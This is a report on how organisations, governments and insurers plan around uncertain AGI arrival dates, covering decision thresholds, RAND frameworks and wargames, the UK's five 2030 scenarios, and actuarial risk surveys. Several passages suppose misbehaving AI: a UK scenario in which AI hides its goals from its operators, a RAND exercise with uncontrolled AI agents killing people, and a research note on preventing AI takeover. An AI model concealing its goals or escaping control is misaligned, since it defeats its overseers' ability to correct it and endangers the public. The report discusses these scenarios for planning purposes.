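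| Loss comes later, after a warning | 16% | 28% |
| Loss comes later, without a warning | 4% | 7% |
| Warning appears but no loss follows | 15% | 10% |
| Average cost of preparing now | 3 million | 3 million |
| Average cost of never preparing | 2.5 million | 5 million |
| Average cost of waiting for the warning | 1.8 million | 3.3 million |

In the left-hand column, a firm that waits pays for preparation in 31% of futures and suffers the loss in 9%. Its expected cost is about 1.8 million, which makes waiting the cheapest choice. In the right-hand column, too many of the losses occur before a firm that waited could be ready, so the firm should prepare now.

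A trigger is therefore useful only if the time between the sign and the harm is longer than the time needed to respond. It can be worth paying to shorten the response. The manual-writing company might test a new records system on one department so that it could move the rest in six months instead of two years. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), applies similar reasoning to AI developers. Because early dates are plausible, it recommends that they keep an "anytime" approach, meaning safety measures they could put in place at short notice.

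### Projects that take years

Some preparation can't be hurried, and it may be finished too late. Ord's example is a book, which takes about five years from planning to influencing readers. He gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Many people in the field seem to apply a larger discount. When someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, he guesses that it remains the best about half the time after allowing for the chance that transformative AI arrives early.

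Ord still recommends that governments, academics and civil society give early dates more weight than their probability alone justifies, because the world is least prepared for them. He worries that specialists in AI risk may already give them too much weight. A reader who replied to *Broad timelines* agrees with many of its points but concludes that most people should concentrate on early dates anyway.

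Which date to plan for probably depends on what someone can contribute. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* (2025), a rough research note, compares the value of preventing an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, if AI research is fully automated in 2027, 2035 or 2045. Its two authors estimate that preventing a takeover would be worth 29% or 54% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, because they expect the rest of the future to go better. Planning for 2027 therefore makes sense only for people who could reduce the risk of takeover by that much more in the 2027 case. The note finds this plausible for experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately. It advises funders to plan for dates nearer 2035, since new projects need time before they can absorb large sums.

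The percentages come from multiplying guesses about things like China's future influence, so I wouldn't base a budget on them. But the distinction between people who can act this month and money that takes years to put to use also applies to ordinary organisations.

### RAND's framework

Sarma and colleagues offer the fullest framework for planning around AGI dates. They recommend using forecasts to choose and organise scenarios instead of optimising for a single date. In their framework, planners look for plausible futures that would matter a great deal and have had too little preparation. Their examples from defence planning are a crisis over Taiwan and an attack like that of 11 September 2001.

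They then sort policies by how much they depend on the date. Some are useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a different technology. For a government, these include employing technical staff, developing the ability to test AI systems, and supporting forums for international coordination. Members of Congress and security experts discussed such actions, which they called "no-regrets", at a January 2026 meeting (Federation of American Scientists, 2026).

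Other policies make sense only for particular dates, such as strict near-term safety requirements if AGI is close, or a wait-and-see approach to jobs if it isn't. Sarma and colleagues want decision-makers to state their timing assumptions openly and say when they will review them.

A preparation can also be safe to postpone because better help will be available later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives preparing for nanotechnology as an example, since nanotechnology will probably come late in a period of very fast progress, when advanced AI could help people deal with it. Work to prevent a small group from seizing power is not safe to postpone, because by then it may be too late to stop them.

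The framework gives each area of policy its own kind of trigger.

| Area | What should prompt action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | A demonstrated ability, ideally before release | A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists |
| Research, talent and computing | Nothing; support continues throughout | Programmes take years to mature, and stopping and starting is expensive |
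| Jobs, education and training | Measured changes in employment, wages and productivity | Disruption over several years leaves time to adjust |

The third row is the weakest. Sarma and colleagues concede that if AI quickly automated a broad range of office work, retraining might fail because there would be no comparable new jobs. Even in the slower case, a government needs years to pass laws and set up training programmes, unemployment insurance and benefits that workers can take from job to job. It can wait for the labour statistics before funding these programmes, but it has to have them in place by then.

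The lead researcher of the RAND review wrote outlines, and language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and later Claude Opus 4.5) drafted the text. The human team checked and revised the drafts, which contained invented references and misattributed quotations, and each author checked every citation before publication. At least one mistake remains, a confusion between the two definitions of high-level machine intelligence. This doesn't affect the planning advice, but anyone who borrows a figure from the review should check it against the original source.

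### Have the triggers already been met?

Sarma and colleagues give two examples of events that should make planners revise any assumption of a late date: AI completing multi-week software projects without help, and AI automating more than half of AI research. Both seemed distant when Sarma's team wrote in early 2026, but they are now close enough to show how hard it is to write a good trigger.

METR's November 2026 results put the 50% time horizon at about a working week. At the latest doubling rate, it would reach two weeks around March 2027. But the trigger doesn't specify a success rate, and a manager would hardly say an AI could "complete" two-week projects if it failed half of them. The trigger doesn't specify the kind of project either. If Redwood Research is right that horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check, AI has already passed the two-week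 threshold on those tasks.

Longer tasks are also harder to measure. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of a METR task that takes programmers about eight hours. Timing people on projects of several weeks costs far more, and a reliable test needs many such projects.

The research trigger is even vaguer. Winter and Bullock (2026) note in *Radical Optionality* that engineers at some leading companies report that AI writes a significant majority of the code for the next generation of models. If "research" means lines of code, AI passed 50% some time ago. If it means time saved, METR's 1.7-fold speed-up implies a share of about 41%. If it means work done without people, the figure is much lower. According to a summary by Globaia, METR found that the speed-up at Anthropic comes mainly from AI helping researchers, and that AI can't yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions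 to the most important parts of training. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic likewise describes delegating a growing share of development to AI, but not all of it.

Someone also has to decide whether a trigger has been reached. In one exercise in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, a leading US company asked for government support after passing a performance threshold that it claimed was AGI. Participants had to judge whether such technical claims were true, and they stressed that the government needed the expertise to do so.

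A better version of the software trigger might read: "An outside tester reports that an AI finishes at least 80% of a fixed set of 30 unseen projects, each of which took a professional two to four weeks." The numbers are only an illustration, but the trigger needs to be specific enough that two people reading the same report in 2028 would agree on whether it had happened.

The RAND review recommends explicit triggers tied to observable events, but its chapter on strategy warns against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically, because AI has already passed professional exams and scored near the maximum on difficult tests without any dramatic change in policy. An organisation can reconcile the two by having a trigger start a review instead of an action. The plan would name who meets, how soon, and which prepared responses they must accept or reject. Automatic responses suit cheap,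 reversible steps, such as a pause on signing ten-year leases, but a review is safer for an expensive or permanent step, such as closing a graduate scheme.

Organisations should also review their plans on fixed dates, in case no trigger is met. Sarma and colleagues suggest jointly tracking tests of unfamiliar reasoning, automation of AI research, productivity, the cost of training runs, and abilities with security uses. A short review every three or four months seems enough for most organisations, given that the AI Futures Project's August forecasts lasted less than three months.

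### Is it worse to prepare too little?

Many people argue that organisations should plan for early AGI because preparing too little would be far worse than preparing too much. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards and governments may regulate in a panic. If it arrives in 2050 instead, a government that began preparing in the 2020s will have paid early for testing laboratories and skilled staff, but it can use them in the meantime.

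Winter and Bullock make a strong version of this case. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and build up the staff, information and legal powers to regulate well later. Recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so a government that waits until the risks are unmistakable will probably be too late to respond proportionately. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 456*, endorses their view that the policies would cost little compared with the possible benefits, while failing to act is "potentially catastrophic". Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that such a government would oversee.

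One objection is that money and attention spent on AGI can't go to present problems, including harms from the AI systems people already use. Another is that rules written too early are often bad. Winter and Bullock accept this and cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a US law on home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. Sarma and colleagues add that compliance costs favour large companies over start-ups, and that nobody can count the inventions a rule discouraged. Because these drawbacks are spread out and hard to see, decision-makers can easily give them too little weight.

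The most serious problem is that the argument can justify almost any spending. Winter and Bullock write that governments should be willing to spend an almost unlimited amount, and that even a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted would be justified a thousand times over. If the catastrophe would cost 10 trillion, a programme costing 1 billion pays for itself by lowering the chance of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. Nobody can measure an effect that small, so supporters of any programme can claim it, even when two programmes have opposite aims.

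Winter and Bullock reject a similar argument for banning AI research, replying that the benefits of AI could be as boundless as the harms and that a ban might increase the risk. The same doubt applies to the spending they propose, since a badly designed agency could do harm. They limit their proposal to measures that seem likely to do more good than harm, but people usually disagree about which measures those are.

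The rule in the worked example already accounts for the unequal costs. The firm's threshold is 5% instead of 50% because the loss is twenty times the cost of preparation. A planner who uses that rule and also chooses an unusually early forecast "to be on the safe side" has counted the unequal costs twice. It is more honest to use the best available probability and account for the costs only in the threshold.

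### Forecasts that change the date

Published forecasts of AGI can change when it arrives, because people act on them. The discussion so far has assumed that planners are estimating a date that forecasts don't affect.

Moore's law is the standard example of a forecast that helped make itself true. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling regularly. Chip companies came to treat the trend as a schedule. Each expected its rivals to keep up, so each invested enough to keep up too, and from the 1990s the US industry's shared technology roadmaps used the trend as their baseline. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because everyone in the industry knew that a company that didn't keep pace with the trend would fall behind its rivals.

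AGI forecasts can work in the same way. In the earlier hypothetical example of training costs, developers reached the necessary computing power around 2040 if their budgets kept growing and around 2053 if the budgets stayed flat. If investors fund that growth because they have read that AGI will arrive by 2040, the forecast helps make itself come true. Forecasts of late AGI could reduce investment and so delay it.

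AGI forecasts are only partly comparable to Moore's law, which described a pace that a company could check with each new chip. AGI is a distant goal with no agreed definition. Money can buy chips, but if AGI needs an idea that nobody has had, a confident forecast might attract more people to look for it without ensuring that they find it.

Forecasts can also prevent what they predict. A government alarmed by a date of 2028 might restrict training runs, and AGI might then arrive in 2033. Critics would call the forecast wrong, although it was a reasonable estimate of when AGI would have arrived without the restrictions. For this reason, Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how the date would change under a particular investment programme or treaty. A single probability that doesn't depend on the government's actions gives it little help in choosing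 between policies.

People may also publish dates to influence others. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that shifting timelines often reflect funding cycles and competition between companies. According to the paper, promoters present AGI as close when they want investment and light regulation, yet it stays distant enough that no missed date disproves it. Forecasts made for these reasons can still turn out to be right.

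A single small firm's plan won't affect when AGI arrives, so the firm can ignore most of this except how its competitors act on the same forecasts. If most firms in a market reorganise their records and procedures because they expect AGI by 2033, AI systems will be easier to adopt there, and the firm that waited may face its 10 million loss sooner than the forecast implied.

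## How do governments plan for AGI by 2030 or 2035?

Government departments need to plan on similar assumptions, or one will train people for jobs that another expects to disappear. To address this, the UK government published *AI Scenarios 2030* in June 2026. It describes five contrasting versions of the world in 2030, which the government wants all departments to use as a common baseline. The Government Office for Science wrote the document with the AI Security Institute and the technology department, and labelled it "not a statement of policy".

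### Six uncertainties, five futures

Twelve departments, including the Treasury and the ministries of defence, health and education, took part in the workshops, as did the AI Security Institute. Sixteen outside experts reviewed the work or gave advice, including Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, economists such as Diane Coyle and Anton Korinek, and researchers from universities and think tanks. Nobody on the list represents a trade union or an employers' association, although a large part of the document is about jobs.

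The office started with six "critical uncertainties", factors that matter a great deal for the future of AI and are hard to predict. It then scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on all six.

| | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Distribution and access (5 = many developers, open to all) | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
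| Security (5 = AI acts as intended, little misuse) | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Adoption | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Labour displacement | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The scores cover the plausible range for 2030, so even a capability score of 1 means AI is substantially better than today's. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks and can finish some projects that take an experienced person a month or longer. In Take-Off, AI automates AI research, and from 2029 the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

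The office's glossary defines AGI as human-level or higher performance across most cognitive tasks. By that definition, three of the five scenarios include AGI by 2030, though only Take-Off also meets the AI Futures Project's stricter definition. The office advises policymakers not to "over-fixate" on the threshold, because people disagree about exactly where it is and AI could transform society before reaching it.

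### Jobs don't follow from capability

| Scenario | How fast AI spreads | Jobs by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Like electricity in the early 20th century | Firms cut junior, routine roles or simply hire fewer people |
| Open Frontier | Like the internet in the early 21st century | Technology, finance and professional firms lay off junior staff and some managers, who mostly find new work, often at lower pay |
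| Augmented Growth | Like smartphones in the 2010s | Unemployment stays stable and real wages grow as they did in the 2000s |
| Transformation Economy | Faster than any earlier technology | Unemployment reaches recession levels, and only half of those replaced find new jobs |
| Take-Off | Faster than any earlier technology | Unemployment rises above recession levels while the economy grows rapidly |

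More jobs are lost in the Open Frontier scenario than in Augmented Growth, even though its AI is weaker. In Augmented Growth, scarce computing power, the law and social expectations keep people involved in most tasks, and most firms use AI to produce more instead of cutting staff. In Transformation Economy, AI is equally capable but much cheaper than an employee, so most firms automate, and much of the profit goes abroad. Even if a labour ministry knew the exact date of AGI, it would not know which of these last two scenarios to prepare for.

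The scenarios omit an important combination, very capable AI with low adoption. In every scenario where capability scores 3 or more, adoption scores 4 or 5. The office concedes that adoption of very capable AI could stay low if legal, organisational and cultural barriers persist. People who regard AI as a normal technology would expect roughly this outcome if AGI arrived in 2030, with little change in national employment for years afterwards. Testing a policy against all five scenarios would not show a department how the policy would perform in that case.

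### No probabilities

The project's scope did not include estimating how likely each scenario is. The office argues that calculating probabilities can't resolve the uncertainty when even the range of possible outcomes is unknown. It chose the five scenarios to contrast with one another and to challenge officials' assumptions, so the presence of AGI in three of them does not mean that the government sees a 60% chance of it by 2030.

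A department that wants to weigh the cost of preparing against the chance of a loss therefore has to find a probability elsewhere, and the estimates from surveys and forecasting platforms differ widely.

AI has already surpassed part of what the slower scenarios projected for 2030. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI in 2030 beats experts in software engineering, cybersecurity and optimisation but remains "limited at producing novel insights". AI far outperforms experts in mathematics only in the more capable scenarios. Five months after the office published the scenarios, Claude and an Anthropic mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Williams reported. The office also cited a doubling time of about seven months for the length of tasks that AI can complete, roughly twice METR's latest figure.

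Other parts of the slow scenarios still seem to lie in the future. In Slow Burn, for example, AI has a basic ability to learn while in use, which today's systems largely lack. Slow Burn remains a reasonable description of how cautiously employers might use AI, but a department should update the AI capabilities in the scenario before testing a policy against it.

### What the office revised

The 2026 scenarios replace an earlier set, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). The office wrote that set quickly for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, consulting more than 70 experts, but didn't publish it until April 2025. It combined five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, into 32 possible scenarios. It then discarded the implausible ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

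| Earlier scenario | Closest 2026 scenario | Main revisions |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Adoption falls from 2 to 1, but firms find new uses for AI even when progress slows |
| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | Capability falls from 3 to 1, and the benefits of open models get more attention |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption rises from 3 to 5, and general AI replaces narrow tools |
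| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, merged with Unpredictable Advanced AI | Take-Off | Safety falls from Knife's Edge's 4 to 1, and the AI now hides its goals from its operators |
| None | Augmented Growth | New |

The capability scores aren't directly comparable, because the office moved the scale as AI improved. Open Frontier's fall from 3 to 1 means that progress slows from its recent pace in that scenario, not that the office expects weaker AI than it did in 2023. The new document also gives Slow Burn's access score inconsistently, as 3 in the scenario and 2 in the comparison with the old set.

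The earlier set had a single score that covered both how much people use AI and how it affects jobs. Scoring them separately was useful because it let the office describe a world where most firms use AI heavily and few people lose their jobs.

Augmented Growth is the biggest addition. The office left out largely favourable futures in 2023 because the scenarios exclude any new action by the UK government, and most of the experts thought good outcomes would require government action. The same rule applies to the 2026 set. But in Augmented Growth, the EU and the Five Eyes countries, which include the UK, agree on shared safety standards for the most capable AI. The most favourable scenario therefore seems to rely on the kind of British policy that the rule excludes. An official could easily read it as what happens if the government takes no new action, when it is closer to a goal.

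### Instructions for departments

The office recommends three exercises. In backcasting, a department describes the 2030 it wants and works backwards to the steps needed today. In stress testing, it tests a policy against all five scenarios to see where the policy fails and which actions help in several scenarios. The third exercise adds a shock, such as a policy that doesn't work, a trend that stops or an event nobody expected. In one of the office's examples, safety checks agreed by government and AI companies fail because nobody can test a general system for every possible use.

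Officials should also ask how they would know which future is approaching and what they would have to measure. The office doesn't supply a list of thresholds, so a department that wants triggers of the kind Sarma and colleagues recommend has to write its own.

The health department provides the only worked example. It assumed that AI would be highly capable, because it considered the important question to be how the health and care system would use it. It chose three scenarios, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each further into the future. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI sector about what the scenarios might mean for patients, staff and social care.

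This let the department avoid an argument about dates. But by leaving out the two slow scenarios, it also failed to test what would happen if a hospital planned its staffing around advanced AI and the AI arrived late. For a health service, training too few nurses could be as serious a mistake as preparing too late for AGI.

### Rehearsing a crisis

RAND researchers think the United States will probably respond to AGI one crisis at a time, rather than mainly through policies made in advance. Their "Day After AGI" exercises therefore put participants in the middle of a crisis and record which information, capabilities and plans they wish they had.

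An exercise lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 players, who need no preparation. They usually play senior members of the National Security Council, with a facilitator as National Security Advisor. In each of two rounds, they hear about a crisis, discuss the options and advise the president on how to respond. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months ahead, and players assume that politics and technology are otherwise much as they are today.

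RAND ran the Two Moonshots scenario six times and reported the results in October 2025. In the first round, US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, an American company says it has already reached AGI and asks for government support. Players had to judge whether to believe these claims, how much it would matter if China got there first, and whether to help American companies move faster. Many favoured more investment and looser energy regulation, and they also discussed giving companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

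The players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive advantage wanted the government to respond aggressively and bypass its normal procedures to move faster. Those who worried more about the technology's dangers were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

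The players brought their own definitions of AGI, so the exercise can't show that a definition causes a policy preference. Someone who already favours confrontation with China may also tend to see AGI as a decisive weapon. To test whether definitions influence policy preferences, RAND would have to assign definitions and lead times at random and compare the players' recommendations.

RAND reports that another scenario, Robot Insurgency, had 50 players across four runs. Of these, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. One run consisted entirely of current and former officials, but in another 11 of the 12 players were analysts. The results therefore partly reflect how researchers think a government should respond.

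In that scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and a week later investigators trace it to AI agents that nobody controls. Before players knew this, they had to choose between incompatible responses. If China was responsible, they wanted to deter it from moving against Taiwan, but if a rogue AI was, they would need China's help to contain it. They also looked for steps that would make sense either way, such as protecting critical infrastructure and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

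Girven, a RAND researcher, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in the series by autumn 2025, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds. In April 2026 RAND reported on ten more exercises, involving 119 participants, on the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. These exercises all prepare officials for an imminent crisis. They can reveal what should have been built years earlier, but they don't help officials decide how much to spend now on preparing for AGI that may arrive in 2030 or 2035.

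### Canada's five-year horizon

In March 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, held a one-day workshop on AI and national security. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) summarises the workshop. Its main finding is that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including the development of AGI or superintelligence within five years. It adds that this could take as little as one or two years.

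The workshop's five scenarios for 2030 cover more extreme outcomes than the British set. In one, AI is barely better than today's, which Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider unlikely. In another, AI is advanced but falls short of AGI. The other three involve superintelligence that is controlled by several rivals, by one actor, or by nobody. The organisers chose the scenarios to draw attention to neglected security risks, so they are much less useful to a ministry planning for jobs.

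The advice is also more drastic. Cass-Beggs and da Mota want governments to prevent anyone from developing AGI until a legitimate decision-making process has found the risk tolerable. The think tank published this as their opinion, and it isn't Canadian policy. But the Privy Council Office's involvement shows that people at the centre of government thought a five-year horizon was worth a day of senior officials' time.

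### Foreign policy experts on 2035

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, looked further ahead in a survey that received 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June 2026. Brandt and Segal report the results in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power by 2035*. Two questions asked respondents to place the world of 2035 on a scale from 0 to 100. The first asked how many actors will be able to build the most advanced AI, from two or three to dozens. The second concerned AI governance, from common, enforced rules to separate rules in each major country.

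More than 80% of respondents chose the fragmented half of the scale for governance. They were split on who will build advanced AI, with 46% expecting a few actors and 54% expecting many. Only 10% chose a point near the middle. CFR thinks the split reflects two views of the technology. If better AI continues to need enormous computing power, few will be able to afford to build it, but cheaper methods would let many more take part.

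| Other questions | Result |
|---|---|
| A serious AI accident would make governance more coherent | more than 70% |
| A US–China conflict would fragment governance | 53% |
| Actors other than states will gain leverage over states | 75% |
| AI companies will gain the most political leverage of any non-state actors | nearly 70% |
| Domestic institutions are keeping pace with AI | 5% |

The survey questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, had no question about when AGI will arrive. It refers to "frontier AI capabilities", the leading edge of what is possible at the time, so a respondent who expects superintelligence by 2035 could have given the same answers as one who expects slightly better chatbots.

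The respondents were mostly CFR members, 84% of those who gave a location were in North America, and 41% of those who gave their age were 65 or older. Among those aged 35 to 49, 61% expected a few actors to dominate, compared with 32% of the oldest group. Giving the three main age groups equal weight would make the overall split about 49% to 51%, so the even division is not just a result of who answered. However, the survey is a poor guide to what governments outside North America expect.

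### From scenarios to budgets

None of these documents identifies a budget, law or staffing plan that a government changed because of an AGI scenario. The Government Office for Science reports that departments have used its earlier scenarios to test policies, but it doesn't name a policy that failed the test or describe what happened next. The health department's example ends with improved scenarios. The office also mentions two teams studying the economics of AI in more detail, a Future of Work Unit and a forthcoming AI Economics Institute. These may well be a response to the same worries, but the office doesn't say that the scenarios led to either.

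The American evidence is similar. The Federation of American Scientists reports that several participants at the January 2026 meeting with members of Congress argued that the case for early precautions is stronger now that experts expect AGI sooner. They also wanted governments to watch for particular abilities, such as automating research or working independently for long periods, instead of relying on benchmark scores. The meeting produced advice but no legislation or funding.

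Outsiders may not see some of the effects. If a stress test persuades a minister to drop a weak proposal, no one is likely to say so publicly, and security agencies keep their contingency plans secret. Still, governments can discuss five scenarios more easily than they can fund preparations for one, especially when nobody has said how likely any of them is. Sarma and colleagues observe that forecasts rarely influence planning unless senior officials insist on it. A finance ministry could insist by requiring each large spending proposal to state which scenarios it was tested against and what the department changed as a result. Outsiders could then check whether the scenarios had any effect.

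## How do actuaries and insurers treat AGI as a future risk?

The UK government could publish five scenarios without saying how likely each one was. Insurers have less freedom because they have to price a policy before they know what it will cost them. Actuaries work out these prices by estimating how many customers will die, fall ill, crash their cars or face a lawsuit. They also estimate how much money an insurer or pension fund needs today to cover what it will owe.

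Some of these promises extend beyond the dates most forecasts give for AGI. A 25-year-old who joins a pension scheme in 2026 might still be drawing her pension in the 2090s, and even the LEAP experts' median date for AGI, 2050, comes well before she retires. To pay her $1,000 in 2066, the fund needs $208 today if its investments earn 4% a year, but $307 if they earn 3%. Bean and Hall (2026), in *2026 Emerging Risk Survey Results*, a report for two American actuarial bodies, explain that small changes in assumed inflation can also materially change life insurers' reserves and pension funding.

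AGI could change interest rates, inflation, wages and share prices, and possibly how long people live. *Actuaries vs. Eternity* (2025) argues that pension and insurance models have failed to keep up with longevity research, including AI-enabled drug discovery. Longer lives would cost pension funds money, because they pay until a member dies, but would help life insurers, which pay when a customer dies. Liability insurers, which pay when someone sues a customer, often receive claims years after selling the policy. By then, courts may apply rules about AI that didn't exist when the actuary set the price.

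### Four futures without a date

The Casualty Actuarial Society (CAS), the American body for actuaries who work on property and liability insurance, has published an article about AGI in its magazine, *Actuarial Review*. Jim Weiss, the magazine's editor and a risk officer at the insurer Crum & Forster, wrote *Four Futures for Actuaries in the Coming of AGI* in about late 2025, based on interviews with actuaries and insurance executives.

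| Future | What AI does | What it could mean for actuaries |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial Age | Improves steadily and raises productivity | Small insurers become as efficient as large ones |
| Age of Reason | Solves well-defined problems, and might one day choose better goals than people do | Actuaries have to spell out reasoning they normally leave unsaid |
| Dark Ages | Does so much of the work that people lose their skills | Junior actuaries get less practice at writing and checking |
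| Space Age | Behaves in ways nobody can explain, and might act against its users | Risk management has to change, and perhaps the types of insurance too |

These replaced four futures from 2023, when the magazine asked what job AI would leave for actuaries. AI might replace them ("doomsday"), work under their direction ("training day"), rely on them for moral judgement ("judgment day") or change very little ("groundhog day"). Only doomsday implied AGI. In the sequel, Weiss writes that even AGI needn't mean doomsday. The new futures describe how AI develops instead of who keeps a job. They can overlap, since small insurers could become more efficient while their staff lose skills, so nobody could assign them probabilities that add up to 100%.

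The article gives no date for AGI. Jessica Leong, who runs Octagram, told the magazine that "none of us knows how far away we are" and that another sudden leap wouldn't shock her. Len Llaguno, another of the actuaries, prefers a test proposed by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in which AGI has arrived when the economy grows by about 10% a year. That would be a very late signal, because the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected only 3.5% growth even after rapid AI progress. AI could outperform every freelance engineer and still fail Nadella's test.

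Weiss also wrote that improvement in AI had "arguably slowed", relying partly on an MIT finding that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots failed to earn a positive return. That finding reflects how well firms were using AI more than what AI could do. METR later found a speed-up at Anthropic that began around the time Weiss was writing.

The advice is mostly about careers. The interviewees want actuaries to experiment more, learn programming concepts instead of one language, and keep practising skills that AI could take over, as pilots practise flying by hand. Weiss also says actuaries should consider how their work applies to AI, since demand for insurance against AI failures is reportedly growing fast. This advice is sensible whenever AGI arrives, but it doesn't help a chief actuary decide how much money to hold in case it arrives in 2031.

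### Ingram's four scenarios

*AI will Transform the Future* (Ingram, 2026), published in a Society of Actuaries newsletter in January 2026, contains more that risk managers can use in their calculations. Its four scenarios all start from AI's effect on employment over the next five to ten years, a period ending between 2031 and 2036.

| Scenario | Jobs and the economy | Insurers |
|---|---|---|
| Everything Works Out | AI removes jobs gradually over ten years while new firms create others, and GDP gains about 7% | Lower costs, strong investments and new products |
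| Demand-Driven Depression | AI takes over the work of more than 20% of employed people, unemployment passes 10% before retraining begins, and GDP shrinks for over a year | Fewer people can afford cover, claims surge and investments collapse |
| Muddle Through | Several brief recessions, and a growing divide between people who work with AI and everyone else | Shortages of AI staff, and demand for flexible policies |
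| The Revolution that Didn't Happen | At least half of AI firms fail, which costs up to a year's economic growth, but employment is otherwise little changed | Many lose 5% or more of their surplus, the amount by which assets exceed liabilities |

Ingram thinks Muddle Through is probably the most likely of his four scenarios, but he gives no percentages and doesn't use the term AGI. Even in his worst case, the depression scenario, AI takes over only about a fifth of the work. AGI by the LEAP definition could do nearly all desk work, so that scenario would describe early AGI only if firms adopted it slowly. An insurer that tested itself against only these four scenarios wouldn't have tested for fast adoption of AGI.

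The last scenario is based on another report of the MIT finding and on AI companies' losses in 2025. Their revenue has grown very quickly since then, which makes it harder to believe that customers get nothing from AI. But higher revenue doesn't necessarily mean the companies are profitable, so a crash in AI shares remains possible.

Ingram recommends five steps:

1. Decide whether to use these scenarios or others.
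2. Add the details the company needs, perhaps with an AI's help.
3. Work out what would happen to present plans in each scenario, and how to change them.
4. Discuss with the management team which changes they would accept.
5. Choose early warning signals that would bring those changes back for a decision.

Ingram leaves it to each company to find the signals, and choosing them is hard. Unemployment above 10% would come too late to be useful to an insurer, because customers would already be cancelling policies and making more claims. A fall in hiring of young people for office jobs would come earlier, but it could have other causes. Ingram also concedes that the evidence doesn't prove scenario planning makes companies more resilient, although many observers report that companies that do it cope better.

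### What the risk surveys cover

Bean and Hall report the January 2026 round of an annual survey by the Society of Actuaries Research Institute and the Casualty Actuarial Society. More than 350 people, including over 100 chief risk officers, chief actuaries and other senior figures, chose from a list of 17 risks. "Artificial intelligence adverse outcomes" came first among emerging risks. The definition covers any loss from the negative consequences of advances in AI, so losses from a biased pricing model and from a machine that can do every office job count as the same risk. The longest period in the survey question was "three or more years".

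A separate item covers large changes in the labour market. Its examples include technology that raises demand for highly skilled workers or lowers demand for unskilled ones, as computers often have. AGI might do the opposite at first, replacing well-paid office workers before cleaners and builders. Someone worried about that would have had to choose between two items that don't describe it well.

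AI's first place is also partly due to wording. Earlier surveys offered "disruptive technology", which came third in 2025. Hall explains in The Actuary Magazine's *The Risks Reshaping 2026* (2026) that the organisers now use more specific terms. Among the senior group, 8% chose AI as the biggest risk for 2026 itself, but 35% of those at consulting firms did. Those at property and casualty insurers put extreme weather first for both 2026 and the longer term. Li (2026), in *CAS and SOA Publish 2026 Emerging Risks Survey*, calls a single year's ranking "a sentiment read more than a forecast", and suggests that actuaries use it as a reason to re-examine the scenarios behind their capital and reserves.

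Other rankings show growing concern about AI. In the insurer Allianz's survey of business risks, AI rose from tenth place in 2025 to second in 2026, as Carrier Management (2026) reported. The insurer AXA asks about the next five to ten years, which include the early 2030s, according to Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2025* (2025). AXA's 3,600 experts ranked "AI and Big Data" fourth in both 2024 and 2025, according to a table in Atlas Magazine. By October 2026, an Intelligent Insurer headline read *AI overtakes climate change as top global threat*. An expert who fears mass unemployment from AGI and one who fears deepfakes would presumably both choose the AI category, so the ranking doesn't measure how many expect AGI.

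When Australia's Actuaries Institute surveyed its members in late 2024, they put AI and technological disruption at the top of their list of emerging risks. The comments in Actuaries Digital's *Emerging Risks in 2025 Identified by Australian Actuaries* concern hype, cybercrime, pricing and product development, and don't mention AGI.

### What the reinsurers cover

Reinsurers, which insure other insurers, have good reason to look further ahead because they take on many of the largest losses. In its June 2025 report on emerging risks, Swiss Re (2025) looks for risks that are "difficult to quantify" and could have a major impact. The list covers topics as varied as fungi and ultra-processed food but omits AGI, which would seem to qualify. AI appears mainly through deepfakes used for insurance fraud and through skills gaps, where automation leaves a company with too few people who know the job,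 leading to more operational errors and more claims.

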